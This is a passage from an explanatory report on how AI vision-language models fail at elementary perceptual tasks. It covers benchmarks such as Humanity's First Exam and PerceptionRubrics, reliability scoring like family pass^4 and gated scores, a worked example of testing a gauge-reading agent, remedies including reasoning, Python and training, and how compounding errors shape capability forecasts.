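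Experience with one generation of models can also mislead users about the next. GPT-4o often refused to answer when an image was missing, so its users could reasonably conclude that a model would tell them if an upload failed. GPT-5 and its contemporaries often described the missing image instead. By November 2026, all nine models that Gurram and colleagues tested asked for a better image when they received a blank one, although the test's instructions offered this as a possible reply.

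Models' ability to tell left from right improved just as abruptly. On chest X-rays, GPT-5.1 swapped the two sides about three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5.5 never did. Clock reading also improved within months. An overseer who remembers the old failures may distrust a model that no longer makes them. One who hears that they are fixed may trust the model on images with erased lesions, where GPT-6 Astra was wrong more often than not. The same mistake affects forecasts of future AI capabilities on a larger scale. Running a fixed set of cases with known answers on each new version takes hours, whereas learning the same thing from daily use can take longer than the version stays in use.

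## Testing elementary skills directly: Humanity's First Exam and gated scoring

A fixed set of cases gives an overseer early warning only if it covers elementary skills that nobody thinks to check and its scoring doesn't let occasional successes hide failures. Google DeepMind designed Humanity's First Exam, the source of the coffee-mug question, to do both. The company released it on 24 November 2026 with 544 prompts and results for 18 models.

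To decide which skills to test, Kelly and colleagues collected elementary AI errors that people had posted on X and Reddit after the release of new models. They expanded the collection into a trial set of 500 prompts and found that broad categories such as "visual perception" often mixed several skills in one prompt. They therefore divided the material into 23 narrower skills and wrote new prompts for each. Every new prompt had to target a single skill and meet three criteria:

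- Simplicity: the task and the mistake are easy to explain.
- Relatability: people can solve it by looking or with common sense, without expert knowledge.
- Shock value: a failure looks absurd next to what the model can otherwise do.

At least one of five models also had to get the prompt wrong at least once in four attempts. The five were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Of the 321 prompts that met the conditions, the finished test uses 136, spread over 20 skills. Each of these "seed" prompts has three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, making a family of four. A model therefore gains little from having learned the answer to one well-known question, as some did with the r's in "strawberry". Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 79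 families include images and 57 are text only.

The single-skill rule is hard to keep. One prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues class this as colour identification, but a model also has to read the words, find the third letter of each and keep the colours in order, so a wrong list doesn't show that it can't tell blue from green. The mug question likewise requires a model to judge which mugs are in front and spot the steam before it can count. A question's category is therefore better evidence of the skill its writers expected models to struggle with than of the skill that caused an error.

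### Sixteen correct answers

The scoring uses pass@1 for single attempts. It also extends pass@4 (at least one success in four attempts) and pass^4 (success on all four) from single prompts to families of prompts. Family pass@4 is the share of families that a model solves at least once in four attempts, and family pass^4 is the share in which it answers every prompt correctly on all four attempts.

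The "4" in family pass^4 is the number of attempts per prompt. A family has four prompts, so a model needs 16 correct answers (Faisal, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, 2026; Techkoll, *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång*, 2026).

Each model actually answered every prompt six times, without web search or code. Yao and colleagues, whose 2024 work introduced pass^4, have a formula for such cases. If c of the six answers are correct, the estimate is the share of all possible choices of four answers that contain no mistake:

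pass^4 ≈ C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. With five correct answers out of six, the estimate is 5/15, so one wrong answer removes two-thirds of a prompt's credit.

The top five models scored between 96 and 98 percent on pass@1 and 100 percent on family pass@4. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8 percent on pass@1 and 92.4 percent on family pass^4. Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5 percent on family pass^4, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6 percent. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap, which ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

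Astra got about one answer in 45 wrong and failed about one family in thirteen. In a follow-up, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) mistakenly describes the family failure rate as about one failure in thirteen easy questions.

If a model had a 97 percent chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would get four in a row right about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴) and 16 in a row about 61 percent of the time (0.97¹⁶). If it instead got either every answer in a family right or every answer wrong, it would pass 97 percent of the families. The measured average of 85.8 percent is below 97 percent but well above 61 percent, so the errors cluster in certain families. For Astra, independent errors would give 70 percent, more than 22 points below its actual score.

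*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) found much stronger clustering on a different kind of task. A small coding agent attempted each of 128 programming tasks eight times and succeeded in 19.5 percent of the attempts. If each attempt had succeeded independently at that rate, the agent would have failed about 23 tasks all eight times and almost certainly wouldn't have solved any task every time. In fact, it failed 83 tasks every time and solved 10 every time.

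Clustering matters to test designers because asking the same question more often reveals little about other questions. Google DeepMind accounts for this in its margins of error. It draws 136 families at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score, repeating the process 10,000 times to see how much the score varies. Drawing whole families keeps related answers together. A simpler calculation for 136 families gives a margin of four or five points either way for Astra's score and about seven for Gemini 4 Carbon's. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, and Rojas notes that scores also shift with the reasoning settings.

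Visual perception errors accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with them than with errors on text and symbolic tasks. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23 percent. Images appear in 58 percent of the test's prompts, so prompts with images were at least about twice as likely to get a wrong answer as prompts without them.

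These results don't show that the best models are less reliable than people. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed prompt correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt. Astra's single-attempt score is seven points higher, though it covers the variations as well as the seeds. No human score exists for family pass^4, and one would be hard to obtain because a person who sees the same question four times remembers the earlier answers. The scores measure models against perfect consistency, a standard that people don't meet but that is sensible for software that runs unattended.

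### One wrong fact, zero points

Humanity's First Exam combines repeated answers about one skill. An overseer may also need to know whether a model gets every important fact in a single picture right. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this by having 25 models describe 1,038 images crowded with detail and comparing each description with a list of short true-or-false checks, 10,718 in total.

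On average, 3.9 checks per image cover essential facts and 6.4 cover details that models often get wrong. To pass the essential checks for a street scene in Las Vegas, for example, a description has to mention a street and a sign or arch with the words "LAS VEGAS", according to Sina's *霍普金斯大学与StepFun联手，打造能真正"看懂"图片的AI评估标准* (2026). The researchers found the details that models often get wrong by comparing several models' descriptions with a reference description.

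The scoring is gated, meaning that failure on any essential check sets the whole score to zero:

S = G × (detail checks passed / all detail checks)

G is 1 if the description passes every essential check and 0 otherwise. For an image with four essential checks and six detail checks, G depends only on the four essential checks.

| | Essential checks passed | Detail checks passed | Plain average | Gated score |
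|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description A | 4 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 90% | 83% |
| Description B | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 90% | 0% |

A plain average gives the two descriptions the same score. If description B covers a financial table and gets only the total wrong, a reader would be right to consider it useless.

ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite had the highest gated score, 70.07 percent. Sina reports that it passed 95.59 percent of individual essential checks but passed all of them on only 82.85 percent of images. Wei and colleagues interpret such gaps as a disconnect between recognising fragments and understanding a whole picture, but independent errors are enough to explain this one. With 3.9 checks per image, a model whose errors were independent would pass every check on 0.9559³·⁹ of images, or about 84 percent, which is close to Seed-2.0-Lite's result. Unlike the errors in Humanity's First Exam, these barely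 cluster, perhaps because the checks on one image concern different facts. The result gives no sign of a separate difficulty with putting the facts together, but someone who needs every fact to be right would still get a wrong one on about one image in six.

The number of essential checks also affects the gated score. At the same accuracy per check, ten checks per image would lower the share of fully correct images to 64 percent. Gated scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same checks.

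Many models were weak on screenshots of web pages, apps and dashboards. These are the gated scores for three kinds of image and for the whole test.

| Model | Screenshots | Natural scenes | Documents | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 74.9% | 67.9% | 69.0% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 59.1% | 79.2% | 73.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.8% | 68.5% | 60.2% | 61.6% |
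| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 54.1% | 78.9% | 71.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 23.9% | 10.3% | 12.6% |

Wei and colleagues write that almost all models struggle most with screenshots, but their own scores show this for only 15 of the 25 models. GPT-5.4, the best on screenshots, did worse on documents and on natural scenes. No model reached 63 percent on screenshots, which is a poor result for systems that companies increasingly use to operate computers. However, the scores don't measure how often such a system would click the wrong button. An agent that has to press "Save" needs to find one button, whereas a model in this test had to describe the whole screen and got no credit if it left out an essential fact, even one it may have seen.

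The reference descriptions deserve some caution too. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed-1.8 each described every image, ranked one another's versions and rewrote them for up to two rounds. The researchers discarded images on which the three didn't agree, and people checked the rest. This saves a lot of human work, but models can agree on a mistake, as they did about the number of legs on altered animals. A person who only checks a 770-word description may miss the same mistake.

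The ranking doesn't seem to depend much on which model marks the answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, judged the descriptions. When GPT-5.5 judged the descriptions from three of the models, their scores rose by about six points but their order stayed the same. The gated scores also put five models in the same order as Vision Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers to questions about images. Five models is a small sample, but a random order would have only a 1 in 120 chance of matching.

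### Testing an agent that reads a gauge

The ideas behind these tests also work for a single job. For example, an agent might photograph a panel of gauges and have to close a valve when the pressure in a tank exceeds 10 bar. A developer could first list the skills this job requires and find a way to test each one alone. The figures in this example are invented.

| Prerequisite skill | Test of that skill alone |
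|---|---|
| Find the right gauge | Photographs of the panel with the gauges in different positions |
| Read the scale and its unit | Dials with different ranges, some in bar and some in psi |
| Judge where the needle points | Readings across the whole scale, with needles of different lengths |
| Apply the limit | Readings typed as text, including 9.9, 10 and 10.1 bar |
| Choose the right valve | Panel diagrams with the valves moved or renamed |
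| Recognise an unreadable gauge | Fogged glass, glare, and a photograph that failed to upload |

The needle test needs a tolerance. If the scale runs from 0 to 16 bar over an arc of 270 degrees, a needle at angle θ from zero shows

pressure = 16 × θ / 270

so an error of 5 degrees changes the reading by about 0.3 bar. That is harmless at 4 bar and can reverse the decision at 9.8. Many of the test pictures should therefore show readings just above and below the limit. Others should show both ends of the scale.

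The test should use many pictures, all of them new. If an agent has an error rate of e, the chance of no errors on n independent pictures is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives e ≈ 3/n, so a perfect result on 300 different photographs supports an error rate below about 1 percent. Showing 75 photographs four times each also produces 300 answers but supports a much weaker claim, because the agent tends to repeat its mistakes.

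Repeated runs are still useful for testing whether a majority vote over several readings would correct the agent's mistakes. In the plant, photographs taken a minute apart may show the needle in the same position under the same glare, so even frequent readings can all be wrong.

The next step is to test the skills in combination. Suppose the agent finds the right gauge 99 percent of the time, reads the scale 98 percent, judges the needle 95 percent, applies the limit every time and picks the right valve 99 percent. If the errors are independent and every one of them matters, it will complete the job about 91 percent of the time:

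0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 1 × 0.99 ≈ 0.91

A measured result of 96 percent would mean that some errors are harmless, such as reading 4 bar as 4.5. A result of 80 percent would suggest a difficulty that appears only when the agent has to do everything at once. GPT-4.1 may have had this kind of difficulty with unusual clock hands, which seemed to worsen its reading of other parts of the dial.

Finally, the developer should check whether failure on a skill predicts failure on the job. This requires testing both on the same photographs, including those where the agent decided correctly. Here are possible results for 400 photographs, on which the agent made 21 wrong decisions.

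| Result on the skill | Photographs | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Needle read correctly | 360 | 9 (2.5%) |
| Needle misread | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Unit read correctly | 360 | 19 (5.3%) |
| Unit misread | 40 | 2 (5%) |

The agent is twelve times as likely to make a wrong decision when it misreads the needle, so needle reading is a good target for improvement. But dirty glass could cause both errors. Giving the agent the correct reading in words would show whether it then decides correctly.

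Misreading the unit seems to make no difference, but a skill can look unnecessary simply because the test never required it. If all 400 photographs show gauges marked in bar, an agent that ignores the unit and compares the number with 10 will do fine. On a gauge marked in psi, where 10 bar is about 145, the same agent would close the valve at a small fraction of the limit.

Gated scoring suits this job. The agent must read the right gauge, judge correctly whether the pressure is over the limit and choose the right valve, while the pressure to a tenth of a bar is a detail. Missed closures need a separate score, because if the pressure exceeds the limit in only 5 percent of the photographs, an agent that never closes the valve makes the right decision 95 percent of the time.

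### Selection, other routes, training and cost

Critics can fairly say that a test made of questions models fail will make models look bad. The name of Google DeepMind's exam plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge that shows how large this effect can be. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) introduced that test, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, because models were scoring above 90 percent on popular ones. Its makers rejected any question that a leading model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026), and GPT-4o then scored 2.7 percent and o1 scored 8 percent.

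The filter in Humanity's First Exam is much milder. Five models each tried a seed prompt four times, and one error in those 20 attempts was enough for the prompt to pass the filter. Even if each attempt independently had a 97 percent chance of success, a prompt would pass 46 percent of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰). The high single-attempt scores are consistent with this. The scores still overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because of the filter. The filter may also bias the ranking slightly, because 16 of the 20 attempts came from Google and Anthropic models and four from an OpenAI model, and related models may share weaknesses.

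Google DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong, in a public competition that runs until 15 December. New questions will keep the test from becoming too easy. But if they come only from known failures, they will be more strongly selected for model failure than the earlier questions were, so a lower score on a future version won't mean that models have become worse.

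A list of prerequisite skills can also be wrong because it describes how a person would do the job. ARC-AGI-3, the newest set of ARC puzzles, consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. The model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of the levels. A test of whether it could picture the game board as a person does might have wrongly predicted that it would fail.

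The gauge agent might likewise write a program to measure the needle's angle, or get the pressure from an electronic sensor, so it would no longer need to read the needle by eye. This is a reason to test the agent with the tools it will have at work. Models took Humanity's First Exam without code, and Python greatly raised models' scores on BabyVision, so the exam may understate what the same models can do with tools. It is also a reason to compare the agent's score on the skill with its performance on the job, which would show that it makes good decisions even when it can't read the needle by eye.

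Training on the test threatens any benchmark that people care about. Google DeepMind publishes 112 of its 544 prompts and keeps the other 432 private. Developers can't train on the exact private prompts, but they can still produce thousands of similar ones to train on. This isn't necessarily cheating. If a developer trains a model on many kinds of counting and it learns to count, the test has been useful. But the model may learn to count only in pictures like those in the test, as may have happened with BlindTest.

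Keeping the questions secret is also difficult in practice, because testing a commercial model normally means sending them to the company's servers. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (August 2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a Google DeepMind trial of cryptographically secure environments for such tests. In principle, these environments can hide the questions from the developer and the model from the tester. A company that tests its own gauge agent can simply take new photographs whenever it suspects that the old ones have leaked.

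The effort of testing depends more on the pictures than on the number of answers. Humanity's First Exam requires 3,264 answers per model. Six skills with 300 cases each and four runs per case would take 7,200, and 400 photographs for the combined test would add 1,600. An AI model can produce that many short answers quickly, but people need much longer to take and label the photographs. Researchers who trained models on artificial clocks found that drawings are a poor substitute. A developer can start with 30 photographs per skill. An agent that fails ten of them isn't ready, and the other 270 aren't needed until it improves. The developer can reuse the full set on each new version of the model for little more than the price of the computing.

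## What the cases share, where they differ, and what repairs the weakness

The right remedy for a weak skill depends on why it is weak. A larger picture may help if the vision encoder lost a detail, but it does little if the encoder captured the detail and the model doesn't use it. The table gives the most likely cause in each of the main cases and the changes that have helped.

| Skill | Likely cause | What has helped |
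|---|---|---|
| Judging crossing lines and touching circles | The encoder records the detail, but the language model doesn't use it | More space between the shapes |
| Copying a grid of cells | Detail unused on moderately dense grids, lost on the densest | A typed character in every cell |
| Counting legs or stripes | Prior knowledge, together with weak counting | Removing the background |
| Reading a clock | Confusing the hands, or misjudging where a short hand points | Colouring the hands; training on photographs |
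| Following a line | No reliable way to stay on the line at a crossing | Possibly Python (published scores cover BabyVision only as a whole) |
| Folding and rotating shapes | No reliable way to transform a shape and keep track of its parts | Training on similar puzzles, for some tasks |
| Solving picture puzzles | Misread panels, mainly in older models | Accurate descriptions in words |
| Judging organs and lesions in scans | Prior knowledge and clues in the question | Letters in place of the organs' names |

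In every case, the answer has to come from the picture itself because general knowledge can't supply it. Otherwise, the cases differ a good deal, as does the evidence about their causes. Linear probes showed fairly directly that some models don't use detail they have recorded, and altered pictures showed the influence of prior knowledge. The idea that models can't track or transform what they see rests mostly on low scores, so it describes the failure more than it explains it.

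### Longer reasoning

More test-time reasoning is the simplest remedy to try, since it requires no new tools or training. But Kelly and colleagues found that on Humanity's First Exam, it helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. In most designs, the encoder ψ processes the picture once, before the model writes anything. Suppose two circles touch in picture x₁ and have a hair's breadth between them in picture x₂, and the encoder turns both into the same vectors:

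ψ(x₁) = ψ(x₂)

Given the same question, the model is then as likely to write any particular text about one picture as about the other. If it concludes "touching" with probability p, it is right about x₁ with probability p and about x₂ with probability 1 − p. Its average accuracy on the pair is therefore 50 percent, however long it reasons.

When the vectors do contain the detail, reasoning could in principle help, because the language model can draw on them again with every token it writes. But the written steps preserve only what their words express. "The line curves down to the left" may be true of three lines leaving the same crossing, so a model that relies on this sentence may follow the wrong one. In algebra, by contrast, each written line can contain everything needed to write the next.

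Chen and colleagues tested both the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL 235B, which reasons at length, and the Instruct version, which doesn't, on BabyVision.

| BabyVision group | Instruct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine details | 16.4% | 23.3% |
| Lines and paths | 15.3% | 16.9% |
| Space | 23.4% | 20.9% |
| Patterns | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| All | 19.5% | 22.2% |

Nearly all of the gain is in fine details, where it amounts to about 11 of 163 questions. This doesn't quite fit Chen and colleagues' view that models fail because they must put what they see into words, since the exact curve of a jigsaw piece is about as hard to describe as the course of a line. The gain may arise because many of these questions offer several candidates, which a model can check one at a time. Differences in the versions' training may also contribute.

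Other ways of using more computation on an answer haven't done much better. Wizwand's *Multimodal Reasoning on BabyVision (test)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists seven methods applied to a Claude Sonnet model in June 2026, including majority voting, having the model revise its own answer, and forcing it to reason for longer. All seven scored between 20.9 and 24.0 percent, a difference of about 12 questions.

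Models reason much better once they have the facts in words. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict how a real scene will change when someone moves or removes an object or rotates the whole layout. For example, sliding a book across a table also moves the cup on top of it. People answered 87.2 percent of the questions correctly, while the best of 21 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got 58.0 percent right.

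Asking six of the models to reason step by step had no consistent effect. It helped Qwen3.7-Plus with rotated layouts but hurt it on unchanged scenes and scenes with one changed object, while the small Qwen3-VL-4B showed the opposite pattern. Giving the models the scene's three-dimensional data as text raised accuracy by an average of 30.7 points for the commercial models and 10.9 for general-purpose open models. Li and colleagues conclude that recovering the layout from the pictures is a main bottleneck for the stronger models. The gain somewhat overstates the loss in perception, because the data came from depth scans and may have been more precise than anything a person could judge from the photographs.

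### Tools that enlarge, draw or measure

Unlike reasoning, cropping gives the model new visual information. Suppose a gap between two lines is 7 pixels wide, a quarter of the width of the 28-pixel patches that Claude models use. If the model crops the picture to a quarter of its width and enlarges the crop to the original size, the gap becomes 28 pixels wide, and the encoder processes it again at that size. If the software had shrunk the picture, a crop from the original file can also supply detail that the encoder never received. A program can bypass the encoder altogether by measuring the pixels directly.

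Moonshot AI publishes tables of its Kimi models' scores on several tests, with and without Python. These are some of the figures from July 2026, with the score without Python first.

| Test | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college-level questions) | 81.2%, 86.5% | 83.0%, 84.6% | 81.6%, 83.4% |
| CharXiv (reasoning about charts) | 88.9%, 93.5% | 84.6%, 89.1% | 84.8%, 91.3% |
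| ZeroBench (very hard visual puzzles) | 23%, 46% | 17%, 35% | 23%, 41% |

Using Python roughly doubled the models' ZeroBench scores but added little on MMMU-Pro for two of the three models. A ZeroBench question counts as solved if the model gets it right at least once in five attempts, so these scores are weak evidence of reliability.

High starting scores leave less room for improvement, so the share of errors removed is a fairer measure. In the Kimi table from April, access to Python cut GPT-5.4's errors by 61 percent on BabyVision, 42 percent on CharXiv and only 5 percent on MMMU-Pro. This is roughly what we would expect if Python mainly makes up for weak perception. But errors also fell by 51 percent on MathVision, a test of mathematics with diagrams, where Python can help with both the calculation and the picture, and the totals don't separate the two uses.

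A model also has to know how to use the tool. Python raised Kimi K2.5's score on BabyVision by only four points, from 36.5 to 40.5 percent. Its successor, K2.6, scored only about three points higher than K2.5 without Python, but when both used Python, it was 28 points ahead in Kimi's table. Almost all the improvement between the two versions therefore came from better use of Python. A developer who had tried the tool on K2.5 might have concluded that it was nearly useless.

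Drawing has been a less successful tool so far. Li and colleagues gave models AI-generated pictures or a video of how a scene would look after the change, but these had much smaller and less consistent effects than the three-dimensional data. They then checked the generated results for 600 questions about moved or removed objects. Flaws such as missing or deformed objects accompanied 80.3 percent of the wrong answers when Qwen-Image-Edit made the pictures, and 38.3 percent when GPT-image-2 made them. With GPT-image-2, most wrong answers therefore followed a usable picture, which the models still had to match with the original views.

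### Training on perceptual skills

Chen and colleagues tried to improve a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts questions and is trained to make its successful answers more likely. They collected 1,400 new questions in the style of BabyVision and trained the model on them for about three days. The table shows its BabyVision scores before and after training, including the task that improved most and the one that declined most.

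| Group | Before | After | Largest gain | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine details | 12.7% | 19.4% | Completing a flat pattern, 23.3 to 45.0% | None |
| Lines and paths | 10.8% | 9.6% | Metro map, 5.6 to 13.9% | Connecting lines, 12.3 to 3.5% |
| Space | 15.0% | 20.9% | Completing a 3D pattern, 22.2 to 37.0% | Paper folding, 13.9 to 11.1% |
| Patterns | 15.0% | 20.9% | Logic patterns, 11.9 to 26.2% | Rotation patterns, 40.0 to 26.7% |
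| All | 13.1% | 17.9% | | |

Chen and colleagues suggest that line-following didn't improve because it is the skill least suited to words, and this kind of training works mainly by encouraging longer and better-structured written reasoning. The result is too small to establish that. The drop from 10.8 to 9.6 percent is one question out of 83, and the drop in connecting lines is fewer than two questions out of 19. The explanation also fits poorly with the result for rotation patterns, which had the largest drop even though their rule is easy to state.

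The training method offers another explanation. It had the model answer each question ten times, and it learns from the differences between better and worse answers to the same question. If all ten are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. With a success rate of p per attempt, this happens with probability

(1 − p)¹⁰

which is 35 percent when p is 0.1 and 90 percent when p is 0.01. The model started with no correct answers at all on BabyVision's "lines observation" task. The training questions were easier, with an initial success rate of 34.2 percent, but that average covers all the skills together. If the model rarely succeeded at following lines in training, it had little success to build on.

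Li and colleagues' results show how much the training method can matter. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B both by reinforcement learning and by supervised training, in which the model learns from correct answers. Their program generated the training questions from scenes that don't appear in the test. They also measured whether the training carried over to six other tests of spatial reasoning.

| Test | Before | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
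|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceCast-Bench | 34.0% | 37.7% | 65.7% |
| Average of the six other tests | 33.5% | 37.7% | 38.1% |
| DSI-Bench (movement in video) | 37.3% | 47.8% | 47.4% |
| MindCube (scenes from a few views) | 31.2% | 45.2% | 30.8% |
| SPARTQA (descriptions in text) | 28.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% |

Reinforcement learning barely improved the skill that supervised training nearly doubled. The researchers suspect that the tasks were too hard for the model to earn rewards consistently. A lack of improvement from reinforcement learning, as with BabyVision's lines, is therefore poor evidence that a model can't learn a skill.

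Supervised training lifted this small model above every commercial model tested on SpaceCast-Bench, but only about a seventh of the gain carried over to the other tests. Some of the gain that carried over wasn't visual, since accuracy rose by six points on SPARTQA, which has no pictures. Reinforcement learning raised the average on the other tests by 4.2 points, slightly more than it raised the SpaceCast-Bench score. A large gain on the trained test is evidently a poor guide to how much a model has improved on others.

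Six models that other developers had trained specifically for spatial tasks scored between 25.7 and 29.1 percent on SpaceCast-Bench, where guessing would give 25.9 percent. Every general-purpose model did better, including one with only 2 billion parameters, so small size can't explain the specialized models' low scores. Training on artificial clocks also carried over poorly to clocks with unfamiliar hands.

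### A lasting limit or a gap in training?

Chen and colleagues consider the weakness structural and think progress may require new architectures that preserve visual information throughout reasoning. They are hopeful about models that both understand and generate images, since such models could sketch a route through a maze as they solve it.

Rezaee's review of 186 papers supports a broader version of this view. The review describes how researchers in several fields first represented structured data in a language-like form, found that this wasn't enough, and added a separate component to represent the structure. Rezaee describes specialization as "relocated rather than eliminated". In chemistry, for example, models that read molecules as strings of characters couldn't reliably keep track of rings and branches, so researchers added back tools that work with a graph of the molecule.

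Vision-language models already have such a component, the vision encoder, which Rezaee classes separately from systems that do the work in words. So the review is good evidence that text conveys structure poorly, but much weaker evidence that a language model can't learn to use an encoder's vectors. Its classification is more helpful for understanding what happens when a model uses Python, where the program does the tracing and the model's own ability to follow a line may not have improved.

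The small gains from longer reasoning and the modest effect of model size are also evidence for a structural limit. Among the Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL, the model with 4 billion parameters scored 14.6 percent on BabyVision, the 8-billion model scored 13.1 percent, and the 235-billion model scored only 22.2 percent. But these models all come from one family, and a larger model can't learn much about following lines if its training data contains few examples of it.

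On the other reading, models see poorly because developers have rarely trained or tested them on basic perceptual skills. Kelly and colleagues lean this way, arguing that basic failures are a by-product of benchmarks that measure the hardest thing a model can do and hide its unreliability on easy tasks. Developers who work towards such benchmarks have little reason to fix errors such as miscounting a row of mugs.

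The supervised training on SpaceCast-Bench is some of the best evidence for this reading. Li and colleagues adjusted the language model and the connector but left the vision encoder unchanged, and accuracy still rose from 34.0 to 65.7 percent. Unless the model learned shortcuts specific to the test, the encoder must already have been supplying much of the necessary information, and a model with an ordinary design learned to use it. Shortcuts are a real possibility because the gains carried over only to a limited extent, although the training and test scenes were different.

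Progress without tools supports the same conclusion. Some newer models have nearly solved BlindTest, and the best score on ClockBench more than tripled in a year. *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, says that leading models struggled until recently to read an analogue clock or count the items in an image.

The pace of improvement has differed greatly between companies. On BabyVision without Python, OpenAI's score rose by about 15 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while Anthropic's rose by less than one point between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 73.4 percent for the new model on Chartography, a chart-reading test taken without tools, and between 44.8 and 72.5 percent for four others. If the basic design severely limited these skills, the companies' models should all have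 similarly low scores. Differences in training more easily explain such a wide spread, although the companies don't publish enough about their designs to rule out differences there.

The results count against the strong claim that models built around language can't acquire elementary perceptual skills. But these models may still be limited in how well they can follow or transform a continuous shape without tools. The highest BabyVision scores don't settle this, because the models with those scores could use Python. The scores on Kimi's own PerceptionBench don't settle it either, because no human score is given for comparison.

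A more decisive experiment would train a model to follow lines using supervised examples, with the correct route marked at every crossing, and then test it without Python on lines drawn in new styles. Success would mean that the earlier failures came from a lack of training. If the model learned other visual skills from similar training but still lost the line at crossings, the case for a structural limit would be much stronger.

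## How uneven competence distorts capability forecasts

A long task can call on the same elementary skill dozens of times, so a small improvement in the skill can have a large effect on the task. Take an agent that enters expense claims in a company's accounting program. For each claim it has to find the total on the receipt, find the right box on the screen, and check that the number it typed is there. If a batch of claims takes n such looks, each look is right with probability p, and one wrong look spoils the batch, the agent succeeds with probability

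S = pⁿ

When a task requires 30 correct looks, raising the reliability of each look from 97 to 99.5 percent raises the success rate from about 40 to about 86 percent. On a test of single looks, the same improvement is only 2.5 percentage points, which a small test could easily miss.

Error rates are a better warning sign of such a change than accuracy is. In this table, the error rate halves from each row to the next.

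| Wrong looks per 100 | Accuracy on single looks | Success on a batch of 30 looks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 88% | 2% |
| 6 | 94% | 16% |
| 3 | 97% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 98.5% | 64% |
| 0.75 | 99.25% | 80% |

Someone who watched only the finished batches would see almost no success at first, then a rise from 16 to 64 percent in two steps, and might look for a breakthrough to explain it. In fact the error rate fell by half every time. The formula also gives the number of looks at which the agent succeeds half the time:

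n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

If a single misperception fails the task and errors are independent, an agent that sees correctly 97 percent of the time has a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes about 23 looks. At 99.5 percent accuracy, it has the same chance on a task that takes about 138. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can manage, so task length grows exponentially if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals.

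### Clustered errors, corrections and detours

The formula assumes that errors occur at random, that any single error makes the whole task fail, and that every observation has to use vision. When any of these assumptions is wrong, the agent usually does better than the formula predicts.

Suppose 90 percent of the batches contain clear receipts and the rest contain poor scans. The agent gets 99.5 percent of looks right on the clear receipts and 74.5 percent on the poor scans. The average is still 97 percent, but the agent completes about 77 percent of the batches instead of 40 percent, because most of its errors fall in batches that it would have failed anyway. Clustering also delays the last part of the improvement, because the agent can't complete much more than 90 percent of the batches until it can read the poor scans, however good it becomes at clear receipts.

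Real agents show this pattern. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by the evaluation group METR, reports results for a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent had had a 50 percent chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2 percent of the tasks.

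Corrections can matter even more than clustering. If an agent that is right on 97 percent of looks notices four-fifths of its errors and looks again, with the same chance of success, its effective reliability rises to

0.97 + 0.03 × 0.8 × 0.97 ≈ 0.993

and it completes 82 percent of the batches with no improvement in its vision. How many errors it notices depends on the task. A click on the wrong button usually opens the wrong window, which is easy to spot, while a misread total looks like any other number.

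An agent can also get some of its information without using vision. If the accounting program supplies its data as text and only 6 of the 30 looks require vision, an agent that is 97 percent reliable on each of those six and makes no errors with the text will succeed 83 percent of the time. A forecaster who knows only how well a model sees could therefore misjudge its success rate by a factor of two.

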